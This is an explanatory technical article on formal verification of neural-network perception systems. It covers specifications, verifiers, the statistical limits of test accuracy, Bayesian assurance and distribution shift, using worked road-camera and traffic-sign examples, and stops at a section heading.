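# Formal assurance of deep neural networks: from high accuracy to guaranteed correctness in perception

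## What a specification and a proof add to a trained network

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, such as a camera image, into a statement about the world, for example that the object ahead is a pedestrian or that the car is half a metre left of the centreline. Engineers usually judge such a network by its accuracy, the share of a set of labelled examples that it answers correctly. Formal assurance aims to prove that the network meets a specification, which states mathematically which inputs are covered and which outputs are acceptable for them. The proof must hold for every covered input, including those never tested. The methods come from formal verification, which engineers have long applied to circuits and conventional software.

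### The network as a function

A network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns another list, f(x). For a greyscale image, x holds the brightness of each pixel. A classification network returns one score per category, and the highest score decides the label. A regression network returns quantities, such as a distance or an angle. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes the function as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear step, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

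*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two networks small enough to work through by hand. Both take two numbers, pass them through three ReLU units and return one number. The first uses only the weights 0, 1 and −1 and returns exactly the larger input. The second has the same structure but weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. Given the pairs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. It seems to approximate the maximum, but a reader cannot tell by glancing at the weights whether it stays close for other pairs.

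Developers train a perception network on labelled examples, each pairing an input with its right answer. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights, which nobody picks by hand, to shrink the gap between its outputs and the labels. *RBT4DNN* (2025) describes the aim as approximating an unknown target function, which the examples illustrate, closely enough that the approximation also holds for inputs outside the training data. Developers then measure test accuracy, the share of right answers the trained network gives on labelled examples kept back from training.

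The running example comes from Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*. A camera at a fixed height above a straight road with a centreline and two side lines can shift sideways and turn. The network takes a 32 × 32 pixel greyscale image and estimates the camera's sideways offset from the centreline and its viewing angle. The offsets of interest range from −40 to 40 units, where a unit is roughly 5 centimetres, and the angles range from −60° to 60°. The road is simulated. A program computes each pixel by tracing a ray from the camera to the road or the sky, so the exact camera position is known for every image. Yang and Rinard trained the network on 130,000 of these images and validated it on another 1,000.

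An estimate of a continuous quantity will almost never be exactly right, so measuring accuracy requires a tolerance, the largest error that still counts as correct. With a tolerance of two units (about 10 centimetres), for instance, the network's accuracy on offset would be the share of test images for which its estimate is within that distance of the truth.

### A claim about a sample and a claim about a set

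Suppose the road network's output is within tolerance on 990 of 1,000 test images. Anyone can confirm this 99% accuracy by running the same images again, and we can use statistics to estimate, with a margin of error, the network's accuracy on other images sampled in the same way. But the test result does not rule out a large error on an image taken one centimetre to the left of a test position.

A single bad image refutes the claim "within tolerance on every covered image", and tests can establish it only if they include every such image. Testing them all is infeasible. If each of the 1,024 pixels can take 256 grey levels, the number of possible images has 2,467 digits. The road scene can produce only a tiny fraction of these, but offset and angle vary continuously, so testing every camera position is also impossible.

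The universal claim has a standard form:

*for all x, P(x) implies Q(x, f(x)).*

The input condition P defines which inputs the claim covers. For the road network, P(x) holds when x is an image that the camera could take from some offset between −40 and 40 units and some angle between −60° and 60°. The output condition Q defines which outputs are acceptable. Here, Q holds when the estimates of offset and angle are both within tolerance of the camera's true values. If an image does not satisfy P, such as a photograph of a cat, the network can return any numbers without violating the claim.

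Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call P and Q the precondition and the postcondition, as programmers do, and let Q depend on the output alone. That is enough for a rule that forbids a certain output throughout some region of inputs. A claim that a perception network is correct needs x inside Q as well, since the right answer changes from image to image. (Where Q is to get the right answer from is a harder matter, and much of the work of defining correctness goes into it.)

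A proof is only as useful as the P, Q and tolerance that people choose for it. Yang and Rinard proved that, for every image in the covered range, the offset error is at most 12.66 units and the angle error at most 7.13°. The offset bound is about 63 centimetres, which might be tolerable for telling which lane a car is in but hopeless for keeping it centred there, and the proof doesn't show which use is intended. They also searched for bad cases by sampling camera positions on a fine grid, and the largest offset error they found was 9.12 units. The true worst case is therefore between 9.12 and 12.66 units. An upper bound requires a proof, because sampling can only raise the lower bound.

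### Verifiers and counterexamples

A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a network meets its specification or to find a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P but whose output fails Q.

Bollig's untidy network is small enough to show both outcomes. Let P cover all pairs of numbers between 0 and 100, and let Q require an output within 1 of the larger number. The three pairs given earlier all pass, with errors of about 0.05, 0.03 and 0.21, so accuracy on that test set is 100%. But the network outputs 107.9 for the pair (100, 0), which is a counterexample, so the claim is false.

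P can be narrowed to the pairs whose second number is at least as large as the first. For these pairs, two of the ReLU units pass their values on unchanged and the third returns zero, so the network reduces to a linear formula, −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07. This formula differs from x₂, the larger number, by at most 0.69, which happens at (100, 100). Q therefore holds for every pair in the region, which sampling could not establish because there are infinitely many pairs. Verifiers automate this kind of reasoning for networks with far more inputs and units, where the number of possible on-off patterns among the ReLUs makes the work hard.

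In practice an engineer gives the verifier a file containing the network and a query stating the property. The common language for queries is VNN-LIB, which many verifiers use in a yearly competition. A VNN-LIB query is a list of inequalities on inputs and outputs, and the verifier looks for values that satisfy all of them. The engineer therefore has to negate the claim and ask for an x for which P holds and Q fails. If the verifier shows that no such x exists, the claim is proved. The format is clumsy, and Cordeiro and colleagues mention a one-line property of a single image that takes a couple of thousand lines to write out. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 also had no agreed meaning for a query and that, because it had no formal syntax, different verifiers implemented incompatible variants. Their new version supplies both a formal syntax and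 a defined meaning for queries.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. An assurance claim requires soundness. Incompleteness is less serious, since it means only that the verifier sometimes answers "unknown". All the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues are sound, but some give up completeness for speed. These methods overestimate the range of outputs the network can produce, and when the overestimate extends outside Q, they cannot tell whether any real output does. Usage of these terms varies slightly. For example, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound only if its counterexamples are also genuine.

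### Why a trained network has no written requirement

All of this requires a specification. Ordinary software usually has one, or could easily be given one, because somebody wrote the program to do a job they could describe. A sorting routine, for example, must return the same numbers it received, in ascending order. Those two conditions can serve as Q for any list.

The corresponding sentence for a network that recognises animals is much less clear. Bollig suggests that the network is presumably correct when it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but writing down which arrays of pixels show a dog is extremely hard, and anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) met the same obstacle in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, an early paper on verifying image classifiers. They wrote that image classification has no formal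 specification in the usual sense, because the ideal is to match the labels that a person would assign. People use machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general procedure for getting from one to the other. The labels are therefore the only written requirement, and they cover only the inputs that somebody labelled.

Tasks that have a specification give some idea of how much training examples can leave out. *Spec2Weights* (2026) compares networks that a language model wrote directly from a specification with networks of the same architecture trained on data. On addition and subtraction, the written networks scored 100%, while networks trained on 1% of the data scored between 42% and 55%. A trained maze-solving network was nearly exact on mazes of the size it had trained on, but on 30 × 30 mazes it got at most 0.15% of the cells right. Networks trained to compute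 a tax underestimated it for amounts above $500,000, where their training data stopped. These results show that a network can fit its examples closely and still miss the rule behind them. They don't show how well training works in general, because the comparison was designed to favor the written networks by giving only them the specification.

A partial solution is to specify a property weaker than correctness. Huang and colleagues chose local robustness, which requires the output to stay the same, or nearly so, for all small changes to one given input. This specification has a P and a Q, and it doesn't require a definition of a dog. Yang and Rinard object that a stable answer may still be wrong. Their network for road images avoids this problem because the simulation supplies the true camera position for each image, which a camera on a real road does not.

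### Where the difference matters

For a network that sorts holiday photographs, 99% is plenty. The missing guarantee starts to matter when one wrong output can hurt someone.

The oldest aviation benchmark for neural network verifiers is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance task. Its network takes five measurements of the position and motion of an aircraft and an intruder, and returns one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The software's designers specified properties that it must satisfy. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. A network could score very well on average and still break this rule in a small part of its input range, returning "clear of conflict" for an aircraft on a collision course. P is easy to write here because the inputs are a few physical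 quantities, but it is not easy to write for camera images.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect that glare or airborne matter had impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The regulator has not ruled the system defective, and the investigation was still open in July 2026, when the agency requested more data from Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). A proof that covered only clear daylight would not have helped in these crashes, so it matters how much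 P covers and whether inputs outside it are detected.

The largest numbers come from medical devices. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration against its recall records. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recall events, and manufacturers attributed 109 of these to diagnostic or measurement errors, which can lead a clinician to act on a wrong reading. The category does not separate failures of the network from failures elsewhere in the device, so the count only roughly indicates what better evidence about networks could prevent.

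Building a case that a perception network is correct follows a fairly natural order. Developers first measure the network's performance on a sample, because a network that does badly there is not worth trying to prove anything about. They then define what a correct output is and how much error the surrounding system can tolerate. Next, they bound the inputs by turning a description such as "this camera on this road in daylight" into a mathematical set that a verifier can handle. They try to prove the property over that set, and if they find counterexamples, they revisit the network or the definition. Once the system is running, they check that the proof covers the inputs it receives. The whole argument, including its assumptions, also needs a review before anyone relies on it.

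## What a high test score establishes and what it leaves open

Accuracy on held-out images is usually the first evidence about a perception network, and simple arithmetic shows the most it can support. Suppose the network errs on a fraction p of the images it will meet in use, and a tester draws n images at random from the same population. The chance that the network gets all n right is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is small when p is large, so a perfect score is evidence against a large p.

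### The bound from an error-free test

To turn this into a number, set the chance of a clean run to 5% and solve for p:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.*

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Any network with a higher error rate would make at least one error in more than 95% of such tests. A tester who sees no errors can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 3/n. The 95% describes how often the method gives a true bound over many uses. It is not the probability that this network's error rate is within the bound, which would also depend on what error rates were likely before the test.

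Ten thousand images without an error bound the error rate at 0.0003 per image, which means an accuracy of at least 99.97%. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so this bound allows about 32 errors an hour. A perfect score on 10,000 images is thus compatible with an error about every two minutes. To lower the bound to one error an hour, the tester needs 324,000 images without a mistake, and for one error in a thousand hours, 324 million.

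If the network makes mistakes, the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 after one error, 6.3 after two and about 17 after ten. A road network that is within tolerance on 990 of 1,000 images has a measured error rate of 1%, but the test cannot exclude a true rate of 1.7%.

### Frames are not separate trials

The calculation assumes that the images are independent, but video frames are not. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch, point out in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that developers record driving data in sequences, where consecutive frames are much alike, and often record at the same locations several times. Ten thousand frames at 30 a second amount to five and a half minutes of driving. If the view changes substantially only every ten seconds, those frames show about 33 scenes. If the network also gets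 either all of a scene's frames right or none of them, the tester has run only 33 trials, and the bound is 9% of scenes instead of 0.03% of images. Real footage falls somewhere between this extreme and full independence, and the tester has to justify an estimate of where it falls.

Clustering of errors also matters when the network is in use. Thirty-two errors in an hour could be isolated frames, which a tracking program that compares each estimate with the previous ones would mostly smooth over. They could also fall in one continuous second in which the network fails to locate the road, and the error rate per image would be the same. A tester concerned about such failures has to count stretches of driving instead of images, and the five and a half minutes then provide very few trials.

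Similar frames also inflate scores when developers split one recording between the training set and the test set, because the network is then tested on near copies of images it has trained on. Willers and colleagues describe how developers, short of good labelled data, measure on the same test set repeatedly and keep training until the score satisfies them. This selects a network that suits those particular images, so the score overstates how well it will do on others. Labelling mistakes distort the score too, since people usually label images by hand and the test treats their labels as the truth.

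### Failure rates too low to test

Safety engineers often state targets per hour of operation, and the same arithmetic applies. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in 10⁹ hours, a tester needs about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of operation for a single machine.

That target comes from civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote it as the limit on catastrophic failure conditions per hour for an airliner and defend it as reasonable. Over 30 years, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. They object that nobody can demonstrate that a complex computer system meets the target.

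Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They modelled a program that fails on each input with a small probability p, so that the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a ten-hour flight with ten inputs a second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight requires p to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. One copy of the system would then run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies side by side would still wait 114 years on average to see one. Butler and Finelli add that the makers of such expensive systems can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

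Repairing a program after each failure makes it more reliable, but Butler and Finelli's analysis suggests that reaching the required level this way would take far too long. They used data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The common bugs show up first, and later bugs take longer to find, while repairing each one removes a smaller part of the remaining risk.

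Repairs also weaken the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, and they see no way to rule this out except by running the repaired program for a long time. The problem is greater for neural networks than for ordinary software. A programmer can usually confine a repair to a few lines, but retraining can change every weight in the network, and therefore its answers on images that the old version got right.

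Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as American drivers were in 2013. They used the error-free formula in its exact form, n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where n is the number of miles, C is the confidence and R is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 95% confidence requires 275 million miles without a death. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 of them, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

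| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is below the human rate, when it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

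A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need five centuries to drive the miles in the last entry for deaths. The mileages in the columns for injuries and crashes are much lower. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers cannot establish safety through test driving alone rests mainly on deaths and on small improvements over human drivers.

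### Combining a test with earlier evidence

These results limit what testing alone can show. Engineers normally know something about a system before testing it, and Bayesian inference is the standard way to include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test result.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an assessor who starts with no opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. A thousand hours without a failure therefore gives even odds of surviving the next thousand. In the simplest case, prior belief counts as b additional hours without a failure, and the chance becomes (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). An assessor who wants even odds of surviving a million hours after testing for only a thousand needs b to be 999,000, which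 means that nearly all of the confidence comes from prior belief rather than the test.

A good record with earlier products does little to justify such a strong prior. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is 11/12, or about 92%. Mathematical proof may offer better support. Littlewood and Strigini accept it as evidence but have two reservations. The proof may contain a mistake, and even a correct proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They expected better techniques to reduce the first problem greatly but saw no such remedy for the second. For a perception network, the surroundings include everything the camera might record.

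A complete prior is also hard to defend, because the assessor must specify how likely every possible failure rate is. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes using conservative Bayesian inference for neural networks, in which the assessor makes only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most some small number ε. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion after the test.

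The calculation is short when the test produces no failures. Call the assessor's initial confidence θ, and let p be the failure probability that the system can accept, which is larger than ε. The worst prior places θ exactly at ε. It places the rest, 1 − θ, just above p, because an unacceptable network has its best chance of passing the test there. After n clean trials, the confidence that the network is acceptable is at least

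*θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].*

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000. After 10,000 failure-free trials, an initial confidence θ of 50% rises to 71%, and one of 90% rises to 96%. Starting from 50%, an assessor needs about 30,000 such trials to reach 94%. If θ is zero, the final confidence is also zero, however long the test. Prior evidence can therefore replace a good deal of testing, but only if the assessor can justify the value of θ.

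Zhao and colleagues look for that justification in how developers built the network. They divide its error into a part that no classifier could avoid, because people disagree about the right label, a part due to the limits of the chosen architecture, and a part due to imperfect training. Good engineering and verification should shrink the last two, ideally to zero, and an assessor might then have some confidence that they are zero. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), including Zhao, were more pessimistic in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. They wrote that failures of machine-learning models are so easy to find that a perfect model of a real-world task seems unlikely. This objection is serious for an assessor who claims that the network may never fail, but less so for one who claims only a small ε. However, nobody has yet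 established how a proof of, say, local robustness around some images translates into a value of θ.

The method's published results also depend on the assumptions of ordinary testing: independent trials, a network that does not change and a constant mix of inputs. Zhao and colleagues list justifying or relaxing these assumptions as open problems.

Simulation is another way to extend a test. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument after 20 years and found its basic message still valid. They conceded that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. But as the number of trials grows, other doubts become more important, in particular whether the testing apparatus works properly and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. For a neural network that processes camera images, another doubt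 is whether the simulated images resemble real ones.

Littlewood and Strigini also explained that the failure probability testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can pay for. They rejected a common reading of their paper, that no one can establish a probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 100,000. Testing can demonstrate a modest target. If the rest of a vehicle can tolerate a perception failure in one scene out of 1,000, then 3,000 independent scenes without a failure are enough at 95% confidence. Strict targets are easier to demonstrate for a system that acts rarely than for one that processes 30 camera images a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.3 years of testing could show that a system handling one input a day meets even the aviation target, provided each test took a tenth of a second.

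### What driverless fleets can now show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google had 55 self-driving cars and about 1.3 million autonomous miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had reached 271 million driverless miles by September 2026. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, Waymo drives more than twice as far in three months as Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would in a year.

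This is enough to test claims about injuries. Waymo counts 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company calls this an 82% reduction in a statement quoted by Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Together these figures imply about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. According to Kalra and Paddock's table, detecting an improvement of just 20% takes 161 million miles, so chance cannot explain a gap of this size. Part of the gap could still come from how the company estimated the human figure for the same streets.

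An independent study makes the result more credible. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. This reduction is smaller than Waymo's, but it applies to all crashes in the study, not only those that injured someone. Raw crash counts would be misleading here. According to Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026), Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet expanded, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

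It is harder to establish whether the fleet has a lower rate of fatal accidents than human drivers. The fleet's mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the table, but that test allows no deaths, and a single one raises the requirement to about 435 million. Proving a 20% improvement would take more than 50 years at the present pace, but a larger improvement could be shown much sooner. If the fleet's true rate of fatal accidents were 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles would give it a better than 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that its rate is lower than the human one. Waymo could cover that distance within two years. The pessimism of 2016 is out of date in this respect, but only for a very large fleet that is much safer than human drivers.

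All these figures describe whole vehicles. A robotaxi combines several sensors with maps, planning software and rules for stopping when in doubt, so its crash record is weak evidence of any one network's error rate. The record can be good even if perception errors are frequent, because the other parts can catch them. The total mileage also usually spans many software releases, and strictly only the miles driven on the newest release are evidence about it. The figures don't transfer easily to other cities either. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to calculate it for one environment from tests in another.

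### The same network on different roads

Zhao and colleagues define a network's failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of meeting each input it gets wrong. If a car moves to another country, those probabilities change, so the total can change even though the network is the same. Engineers call this kind of difference between the inputs tested and the inputs met in use a distribution shift.

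Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, trained classifiers on photographs of German road signs and then tested them on Belgian and Chinese signs. They wanted classifiers small enough for a verifier to handle later, so they used networks in which nearly all the weights are either +1 or −1. The German benchmark has 43 kinds of sign, with 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. To make the comparison fair, they discarded every kind of Belgian or Chinese sign without a German counterpart and matched the labels of the rest to the German ones, which left 1,818 Belgian and 1,590 Chinese images.

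One of the networks scored 96.45% on the German test images and 88.17% on the Belgian ones. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the same network scored 81.50% on the Chinese images. Its error rate was therefore more than three times as high on the Belgian images as on the German ones, and five times as high on the Chinese images. Random sampling adds only about 0.3 percentage points of uncertainty to the German score, so the test measured accuracy on German images precisely. A larger test of the same kind would not have revealed the drop on the other images.

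Some of the decline may have causes other than the design of the signs. There are 23 shared categories for Belgium and 15 for China, so each test has a different mix of easy and hard signs, and the photographs come from different collections. But a car abroad would also encounter the unfamiliar signs that Postovan and Erașcu removed. Their second network scored higher on the Chinese signs, at 83.9%, but 1.17 points lower on the German ones, so a developer choosing between the two by German scores would have picked the one that did worse on Chinese signs.

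Developers can plan for an obvious change, such as crossing a border, by testing in each country. Willers and colleagues list changes that are easier to overlook. The camera may sit at a slightly different angle on another car model, sensors age, and manufacturers release vehicles that look unlike any in the training data. Engineers describe the intended operating conditions, or operational design domain, using factors such as weather and road type. Two sets of images can match on all of these factors and still differ in their pixels in ways that affect the network.

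### Failures that an average hides

Even when the mix of inputs stays the same, an overall score does not show how the errors are distributed, including whether the network is consistently right on similar images. An ordinary perception network returns the same output for identical images, but a moving camera produces a slightly different image with every frame. A network that is right on 97% of single images could get ten successive frames all right in anywhere from 70% of scenes, if its errors fall in different scenes, to 97%, if they fall in the same ones. A test with one image per scene cannot distinguish these cases.

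A network can also have a high average score and still fail completely on one kind of scene. If that scene accounts for 1 image in 10,000, always getting it wrong lowers accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and a random test of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Developers can collect extra examples to help find the fault. But Willers and colleagues point out that the test set is then no longer a random sample of what the network will encounter, so its score does not directly estimate the error rate in use. Testers can correct for this if they know how often each kind of scene occurs, but for rare scenes they usually don't. A deeper difficulty is that people pick rare scenes by their meaning, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, while a network responds to patterns of pixels and may fail on a scene that looks ordinary to a person.

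A dangerous region can be small enough for a large random test to miss. Suppose the road network from the running example failed whenever the camera was within one particular centimetre of sideways offset and one particular degree of viewing angle. The covered range is about 400 centimetres by 120 degrees, so the bad region makes up 1/48,000 of it. A test at 10,000 random camera positions would miss the region about 81% of the time. A car that stayed in that region along a straight road would receive a wrong estimate in every frame.

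An attacker can deliberately search for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. In 2013 researchers showed that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make an otherwise accurate classifier give the wrong label. These altered images, known as adversarial examples, almost never turn up in a random test because the changes that cause the error are so specific. Willers and colleagues are most concerned about adversarial patches, which an attacker can place in the street without breaking into any car's computer. One patch can affect every vehicle that passes. Postovan and Erașcu observe that weather, lighting and the ageing of signs can also produce misleading images without an attacker.

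To measure this weakness, researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still gets right when an attacker may change each image within a fixed limit. Testers usually estimate it by running attack programs, which gives an upper bound because a stronger attack might succeed where these failed. A verifier gives a lower bound, the share of images it can prove the network gets right under every permitted change. The true value lies between the two, just as the road network's worst error lies between the largest error Yang and Rinard found and the limit they proved. Robust accuracy is still an average over the test images, and it covers only the kinds of change the researchers chose to permit.

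Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Willers and colleagues use the example of a network that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake. At 30 kilometres an hour, failing to detect someone 500 metres ahead will almost certainly do no harm, but common metrics count it the same as failing to detect someone directly in front of the car. They worried that this makes a network look less safe than it is, but it can also make a network look safer. Suppose two networks each miss ten pedestrians out of 1,000, one only at long range and the other only at close range. Both are 99% accurate, but the second is much less safe for emergency braking.

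The Tesla crashes in NHTSA's file, which involved glare or airborne matter, show that failures on real roads can cluster in one kind of scene. Such conditions are a small part of ordinary driving, so a system could fail in them regularly and still perform well on average. Working out how often the system fails in these conditions would also require a count of the drives through glare and dust that ended safely.

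## Writing a definition of correctness for a perception network

A labelled data set is a poor definition of correctness because it covers only the labelled inputs. A program could store Yang and Rinard's training images with their labels and return an offset of 0 and an angle of 0° for anything else. It would give the right answer for every image in the data set but be wrong on nearly every new one.

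Someone who sees training images taken at offsets of 10.0 and 10.2 units will expect the answer for an image taken halfway between them to be 10.1. They expect this because they know how cameras and roads work, but the data set contains no such rule.

### Starting from the state of the world

Yang and Rinard define the right answer by the scene in front of the camera, not by the image. They start with a state space S, the set of all states of the world that the claim covers. For the road camera, a state consists of an offset and a viewing angle within the covered ranges. Everything else is fixed. The camera is 20 units (about a metre) above a straight road, and each side line is 50 units from the centreline. The side lines have a brightness of 1.0, the centreline 0.7, the road surface 0.3 and the sky 0. S contains no curves, shadows or other cars, so the claim does not cover them.

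The observation process g maps each state s to g(s), the set of inputs that the sensor could record in that state. For the simulated road, g is the ray-tracing program, which produces exactly one image for each camera position. A real camera adds noise, so g(s) would contain many images. If noise could shift each pixel by up to two grey levels in either direction, a single position could produce as many as 5¹⁰²⁴ images.

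The ground truth function λ gives the correct answer for each state. Here λ(s) is the offset and the angle, because the network has to estimate both. If the network only had to report which side of the centreline the camera was on, λ would return "left" or "right", and S and g could stay as they are.

An input is feasible if some covered state can produce it:

*x is feasible when x ∈ g(s) for some s ∈ S.*

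This is the input condition P. To get the output condition Q, let T(x) be the set of true answers that are compatible with the image x:

*T(x) = {λ(s) : s ∈ S and x ∈ g(s)}.*

T(x) is a set because several states may produce the same image. The worst error on x is the distance from the network's output to the furthest of these answers:

*e(x) = the maximum of d(f(x), y) over all y in T(x).*

For a continuous quantity, d is the absolute difference. For a label, d is 0 if the two labels agree and 1 if they differ. The network is correct with tolerance τ if e(x) ≤ τ for every feasible x.

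Suppose an image comes from a position with an offset of 10 units and an angle of 5°, and no other covered position produces the same image. If the network returns 11.5 units and 4°, its errors are 1.5 units and 1°. Yang and Rinard treat the two outputs separately, so each can have its own tolerance.

An equivalent form of the requirement leaves out T(x):

*for all s ∈ S and all x ∈ g(s), d(f(x), λ(s)) ≤ τ.*

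This definition of correctness only requires computing an image from a camera position, which can be done with geometry alone. Nobody has to describe what a road looks like in pixels. The network is trained to solve the reverse problem, computing the position from the image, because that is harder.

Verifiers can already handle small problems of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose input includes a true distance. One network turns the distance into an image, another estimates the distance from that image, and the estimate must stay within a range slightly wider than the range of true distances.

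The result depends entirely on S, g and λ. If the simulated images differ from the real camera's, the proof covers images the car never records.

### When one image fits several true answers

T(x) can contain more than one value even for the simulated road. Camera positions vary continuously, but there are only finitely many images with 1,024 pixels and 256 grey levels, so some images must come from more than one position. These positions will usually be close together, so the difference hardly matters.

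If one image fits true offsets of both 0 and 6, no network can guarantee an error below 3 on it. The network returns a single number z for that image, so its errors in the two cases are |z − 0| and |z − 6|. These add up to at least 6, so the larger one is at least 3, and it is exactly 3 when z = 3. A tolerance of two units would therefore be impossible to meet. More training data or a larger network would not help, because the input is the same in both cases. In general, no network can guarantee an error on a single quantity below half the spread of T(x), the set of true values that fit image x.

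There is no midpoint between two labels, so if one image fits both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", either answer is wrong in one of the possible states, and e(x) is 1 whatever the network outputs. One such image makes the whole specification impossible to satisfy.

Widening S can easily create such cases. Suppose S allows camera heights from 20 to 24 units and roads up to 20% wider than the original. A camera 20 units above the original road, at an offset of 30, produces the same image as a camera 24 units above a road whose lanes and markings are all 20% wider, at an offset of 36, because every length has grown in the same proportion. No network can guarantee an offset error below 3 units (15 centimetres) for both. These changes are ordinary. The camera rises from 1 metre to 1.2 metres, and the lane widens from 2.5 metres to 3.

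An engineer can look for such pairs before training by searching for states that produce the same image but have different right answers. If the answers are too far apart for the tolerance, the engineer could add a sensor that measures the camera's height, which would separate the two states in the example. Removing the wider roads from S would also restore a unique answer, but somebody would then have to make sure that the car never drives on them. The engineer could instead loosen the tolerance or let the network return no answer.

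The definition gives every compatible state equal weight, however rare. This is strict, and someone who knows how often each state occurs might prefer to bound the probability of a large error. That would be a different claim, and it depends on those frequencies staying the same.

### Properties that leave out the truth

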